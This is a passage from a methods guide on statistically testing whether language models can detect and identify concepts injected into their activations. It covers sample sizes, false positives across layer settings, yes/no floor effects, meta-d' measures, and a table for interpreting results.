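If the standard deviation between pairs is 1, the test needs 270 pairs, or 540 concepts. That is a lot for a psychology study, but Lederman and Mahowald used 821 concepts, and each pair needs only four injected runs for G. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the test needs only 68 pairs. The concepts set aside in step 1 can be used to estimate the standard deviation before the main test.

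Written answers need larger samples, because a "yes" or "no" carries much less information than a log-odds. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara simulated a test with 32 items per condition and found that the 95% interval for d' would be more than 1.2 units wide. Estimates from the study's small samples were also unstable, with Mistral-7B's d' falling from 0.54 after 68 pairs of trials to 0.37 after 74. The experimenter should therefore fix the sample size in advance instead of stopping when the result looks good.

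Testing every layer and strength separately also raises the chance of a false positive. With 35 independent settings and no real effect, there is an 83% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level. Using the concepts from step 1 to choose a single setting avoids this.

### Written answers at the floor or ceiling

Researchers who can't read a model's probabilities have to count its answers. The percentage correct is a poor summary of those answers. If matching, mismatched and sham trials each make up a third of the test, a model that always answers "no" is right 67% of the time.

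Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models trivia questions and, separately, whether they knew the answers. Gemini 3 Flash said it knew 96% of the answers and got 93% right, and its claims matched its performance on 91% of questions. This was the highest agreement of the three commercial models tested, but its d', which measures how well it told known answers from unknown ones, was the lowest, at 0.68. Nearly all of the agreement came from questions where it said "yes" and was right.

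A d' that compares matching with mismatched trials avoids this problem unless the answers are almost all "yes" or almost all "no", in which case the experimenter should report the raw counts. When every answer is the same, a bootstrap can't give a sensible interval because every resample is identical, but an exact bound still works. If there are no "yes" answers in n trials, the true rate of "yes" answers is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence. For 120 trials, that bound is 2.5%.

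If a model almost always answers "no", varying the strength of the injection may produce some "yes" answers. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* plots how often a model says "yes" against a score for how much evidence it has. The slope of the curve corresponds to d', and the point where it crosses a cutoff corresponds to c. A mismatched-cue test could use injection strength as the score and plot separate curves for matching and mismatched trials. If the two curves coincide at every strength, the answers give no evidence that the model can identify what was injected.

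### When meta-d' applies

Experimenters can also use meta-d' to measure how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. This requires the model to first choose between two alternatives, one of which is correct. The forced choice between X and Y meets that condition, and the model can rate its confidence afterwards, for example from 1 to 4.

The open question "What is the injected thought about?" doesn't meet it. Cacioli originally used meta-d' for open-ended trivia questions by treating correct and incorrect answers as if they were the two alternatives. The d' and the meta-d' then came from the same table of correctness and confidence, which forced their ratio close to 1 whatever the model's confidence was worth. Cacioli replaced the ratio with

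information about correctness = I(correctness; confidence) ÷ H(correctness)

where H is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right and I is the amount by which knowing the confidence reduces it. The result is 0 if confidence reveals nothing and 1 if it reveals everything. Small samples make it too high, so Cacioli shuffled the confidence ratings 2,000 times to estimate how much information would appear by chance and subtracted that amount.

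Even in a forced choice, the ratio of meta-d' to d' is useless if d' is close to zero, as it may well be for a model that can't identify the concept. Ranjan, Makwana and colleagues (2026), who describe *metasignal*, a software package for such measures, warn that ratios become unstable when there are few trials or when some confidence ratings are rarely used. They also found that two programs could give meta-d' values up to 0.14 apart for the same person because the programs searched for the best fit in different ways. An experimenter should first establish that the model chooses correctly more often than chance, and only then test whether its confidence distinguishes correct choices from incorrect ones.

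### Reading the results

Except where noted, the table applies to tests with matched foils, enough concepts and a vector that the experimenter removed before asking the question. "Equivalent to zero" means the result passed the equivalence test.

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| G isn't significant, but its interval extends beyond the margin | No conclusion; the test needs more concepts |
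| "Yes" rises equally on matching, mismatched and unrelated questions with the same baseline | A general effect on answers, with no evidence of detection |
| "Yes" rises more than on unrelated questions, but G is equivalent to zero | Detection without identification; if matched random vectors do the same, detection of a disturbance |
| G is positive only while the vector is active | Possibly a report of a current state, but an altered reading of the question could also explain it |
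| G is positive and equally large for the direct and reversed questions | A match makes "yes" more likely, whatever "yes" means |
| G is positive and equally large for the question about the author | The concept affects the model's judgements in general, with no evidence of a report about itself |
| G is positive with distant foils but equivalent to zero with near ones | Information about the kind of concept, but not about which one |
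| Forced choice is above chance, but G is equivalent to zero | Information that can guide a choice but doesn't affect the yes/no report |
| G is reliably negative | Information with the answers reversed, or a remaining link between impact and baseline |
| G is equivalent to zero, but positive in the copy trained to report | The original model doesn't report the concept under these wordings, although the test could have registered such a report |
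| G is positive with near foils, changes sign when the question is reversed, and is larger for the model than for the author | The report tracks which concept the experimenter injected; whether the model represents the state as its own remains open |
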